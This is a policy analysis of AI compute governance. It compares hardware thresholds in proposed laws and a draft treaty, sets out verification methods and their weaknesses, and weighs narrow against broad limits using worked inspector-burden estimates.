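Sanders had already introduced a bill with a hardware limit in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. It would cover sites above 20 megawatts that use liquid cooling or supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214*. It would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to countries without comparable rules.

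President Biden's executive order set a much higher limit, 10²⁰ operations a second, for cloud companies' reports on large clusters. The same number appears in an older U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*. The next table converts the limits into H100s, assuming 1.25 kilowatts per chip and, for the training limit, a 90-day run at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

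| Rule or proposal | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order (rescinded) | 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking | 50,000 | The cloud company reports the cluster |
| Data-centre moratorium bill | 20 megawatts, with dense racks or liquid cooling | 16,000 | Construction stops |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ training operations | 3,200 | Development pauses |
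| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers | 758 | The exporter needs a licence |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

### Checks outside the chip

On-chip mechanisms are mostly years away, so early versions of these schemes would depend on other checks. These checks differ considerably in the burden they place on the inspected party.

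| Check | What the inspected party has to provide | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Serial numbers and locations | Who should have each chip | Chips sold before the registry began may be missing |
| Physical inspection | Entry to the building and permission to install cameras | Whether the declared chips are there | A count shows little about what the chips are doing |
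| Cloud records | Customers' identities and chip-hours | Who is using a lot of compute | A customer can split a job between providers |
| Power monitoring | Meter readings, which the electricity company may also have | Roughly how much computing a site does | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Satellite and infrared images | Nothing | Large sites, and whether they are running | Small sites look like any other building |
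| Workload classification | Readings of power, network traffic and chip activity | Whether a job is probably AI training | The owner may disguise the job |
| Proof of training | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether a declared run happened as described | It doesn't reveal runs on hidden chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff, and protection for those who talk | Hidden projects and false declarations | Staff may be loyal or good at lying |

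Satellite and power monitoring need the least cooperation, but they work only for large sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A factory owner could easily explain that load in some other way. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. No published study has measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work, such as a climate simulation, for AI training.

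Cloud companies already keep most of the records in the table for billing. A regulator could have them add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reaches, for example, half of a legal threshold. The companies wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data. But a developer who rents below the warning level from each of five companies would trigger no warning unless those companies compared their records.

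In workload classification, a program learns from past jobs how AI training affects a cluster's power use, network traffic and processors, and then uses these signals together to classify new jobs. Ansari reports that, in data centres whose operators cooperated, such programs identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the method against owners who disguise their work.

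Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms could be false. Suppose inspectors check 100,000 jobs, 100 of which are secret training runs, and the program is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the secret runs and 4,995 innocent jobs, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real. That is good enough to decide where to look first, but not to shut down a data centre. The inspectors would also have to work out whether each real training run was large enough to break the rules.

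Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast the cables between groups of chips carry data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests groups of 128 chips with very slow links to the outside. This resembles the fixed set design but needs only small changes to existing equipment. Answers to users' questions are short enough to pass through a slow link, but the corrections that chips exchange during training are too large. The owner has to let inspectors monitor the cables but doesn't have to show them any code.

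### Proof of training

A developer who declares a training run could lie about its size or about the data. One way to check is to repeat part of the work:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records which data it used between one copy and the next.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. In a data centre that both sides trust, they load the copy from the start of each chosen interval and repeat the training.
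4. They compare the result with the developer's next copy.

Suppose a developer has faked ten of a run's 1,000 intervals. If the inspectors repeat 100 intervals, the chance that they miss all ten fakes is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. They would catch the fraud about two times in three, using a tenth of the original compute. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to accept small differences. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved engineering problems, along with data that a cheat has designed to pass the test.

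Repeating declared work says nothing about undeclared work, so inspectors also have to account for the rest of the site's time:

possible hidden operations = (total chip-hours − verified chip-hours) × operations per chip-hour.

A site with 5,000 H100s has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 540,000 are unverified. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, that is enough for about 8 × 10²³ operations, close to the level the draft treaty would ban. Inspectors would have to account for chip-hours very precisely, especially at larger sites.

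Proof of training demands more from the owner than any other check, because the code, data and model are a company's most valuable secrets. The trusted data centre is meant to protect them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Two rival governments would both have to believe that the building contains no hidden way to copy a model.

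### From 1,000 H100s to one gaming card

A worked example shows what happens as the limit falls. Nobody has published a census of AI chips by size of site, so most of these assumptions are guesses, chosen to give round numbers:

- The world has 50 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. This adds 2026 production of about 35 million to the 15 million that existed in January. (Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million, and Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the total.)
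- 2,000 sites have more than 1,000 H100-equivalents each, with an average of 24,000.
- 20,000 sites have between 16 and 1,000, with an average of 75.
- 100,000 owners have 16 or fewer, with an average of 5.
- Five million people own one gaming card at least as fast as an RTX 4090, which counts as a third of an H100.
- Each year, inspectors spend 50 working days on each large site, 4 on each medium one and half a day on each smaller owner. One inspector works 200 days.

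The last column of the table shows how long an owner just below the limit would need to do 10²⁴ operations, again at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | Sites or owners covered | Inspectors needed | Share of AI compute covered | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 2,000 | 500 | 93% | 29 days |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 22,000 | 900 | 96% | 5 years |
| One gaming card | 5.1 million | 14,000 | 100% | 240 years |

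Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 16 covers only three percentage points more compute, but it makes a secret run in one place far harder and requires less than twice as many inspectors. If there were 100,000 medium sites instead of 20,000, the lower limit would require 2,500 inspectors, which a large treaty organisation might still manage. The International Atomic Energy Agency has roughly 300 nuclear inspectors. Lowering the limit to one gaming card would multiply the number of owners covered by more than 200, and most of them would be private individuals with the hardware at home.

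The shares in the table don't account for attempts to avoid the rule, so they overstate how much it would catch. A group would need about 325 H100s to do 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. It could stay under the higher limit with all of them at one site, or under the lower limit by splitting them across 21 sites. Chips for 21 sites would cost around $10 million, which many companies could afford. For the lower limit to work, regulators would therefore have to track chips to detect the purchases, and slow connections between sites would have to hinder the training.

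### The case for narrow rules

A narrow rule applies to organisations that can afford to comply. If records, reports and visits cost each site $50,000 a year, a site with 24,000 H100s would pay less than 0.01% of what its chips cost, while a site with 16 would pay 10%. Many medium sites would probably belong to universities, hospitals and small firms, which use the same chips to model the climate or simulate molecules. The draft treaty would require them to move their chips to a monitored facility or accept monitoring on site.

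Broad rules also create more false alarms and expose more private information. If one owner in a thousand fails a check for an innocent reason, such as a broken machine or a lost form, a limit of 1,000 H100s would produce two false alarms a year, and a limit of one gaming card about 5,000. Each of those 5,000 could lead to an official visiting someone's home. Broad definitions also tend to cover products that nobody was worried about. The American robot ban, for example, turned out to include robot vacuums.

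A wide rule may also lack foreign support, because a government with a few hundred chips in its universities has little reason to join a treaty that sends inspectors into all of those universities. The United States may not join either. In September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. In the same week, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which a narrow rule could provide.

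Scher and colleagues make a good case that a narrow rule can be dangerous even if it covers nearly all the compute, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. In their worked example, a limit of 1,000 leaves out only 4% of data-centre chips, but that is two million H100-equivalents, more than SpaceX's Colossus 2 contains. Thirty-three sites just below the limit could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if their connections were good enough.

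A regulator could add up all of one owner's sites, much as the remote-access rule adds up linked data centres. That would probably stop an ordinary company from splitting its clusters. It would do less against a state, which can set up as many companies as it likes and build the connections between them.

### The case for broad rules

Supporters of a broad rule point out that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. They also want to stop before anyone has trained such a model, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer that can run it, which would take more intrusive checks.

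A narrow limit also goes out of date sooner as training becomes more efficient, and owners can switch to hardware it doesn't count, such as gaming cards. A rule with a lower starting threshold stays effective for longer against both changes.

The same argument applies to which countries a rule covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Casar said some people in the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause for this reason. He still wants one, and his bill would also have the new department seek international agreements.

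But even a low limit would have to keep falling as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, after about three and a half years to give the same protection. If it improves tenfold a year, the limit would have to drop that far after 20 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway.

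Their solution is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

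This is probably the most serious problem with very broad hardware rules. Their appeal was supposed to be that governments can count chips without watching people, but under the draft treaty governments would watch researchers as well. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Readers will find that more persuasive if they think superintelligence is near.

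### Different limits for different duties

Deciding how wide a rule should reach is easier if the rule can set different limits for reporting, inspection and approval. Chip designers and server makers could report every sale of data-centre chips, because only a few firms would have to do the paperwork. Inspectors could visit sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, plus a random sample of smaller ones. Only developers planning very large training runs would need approval. A buyer who put 900 chips at each of 40 addresses would show up in the sales records, even though each site was below the inspection limit.

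Better checks could also replace some broad restrictions. Baker and colleagues point out that American export controls apply to whole countries partly because nobody can verify what a buyer does with the chips. If inspectors could confirm that a hospital in a restricted country was using its chips for medical work, the United States could allow sales to the hospital and still block sales to a military laboratory.

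Such a scheme would not cover gaming cards. In the worked example, they make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, and doing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take roughly 97,000 of them, linked by home internet connections that are far too slow for ordinary training methods. A smaller run on a few hundred cards in one building is much more realistic, and it would not appear in sales records for data-centre chips.
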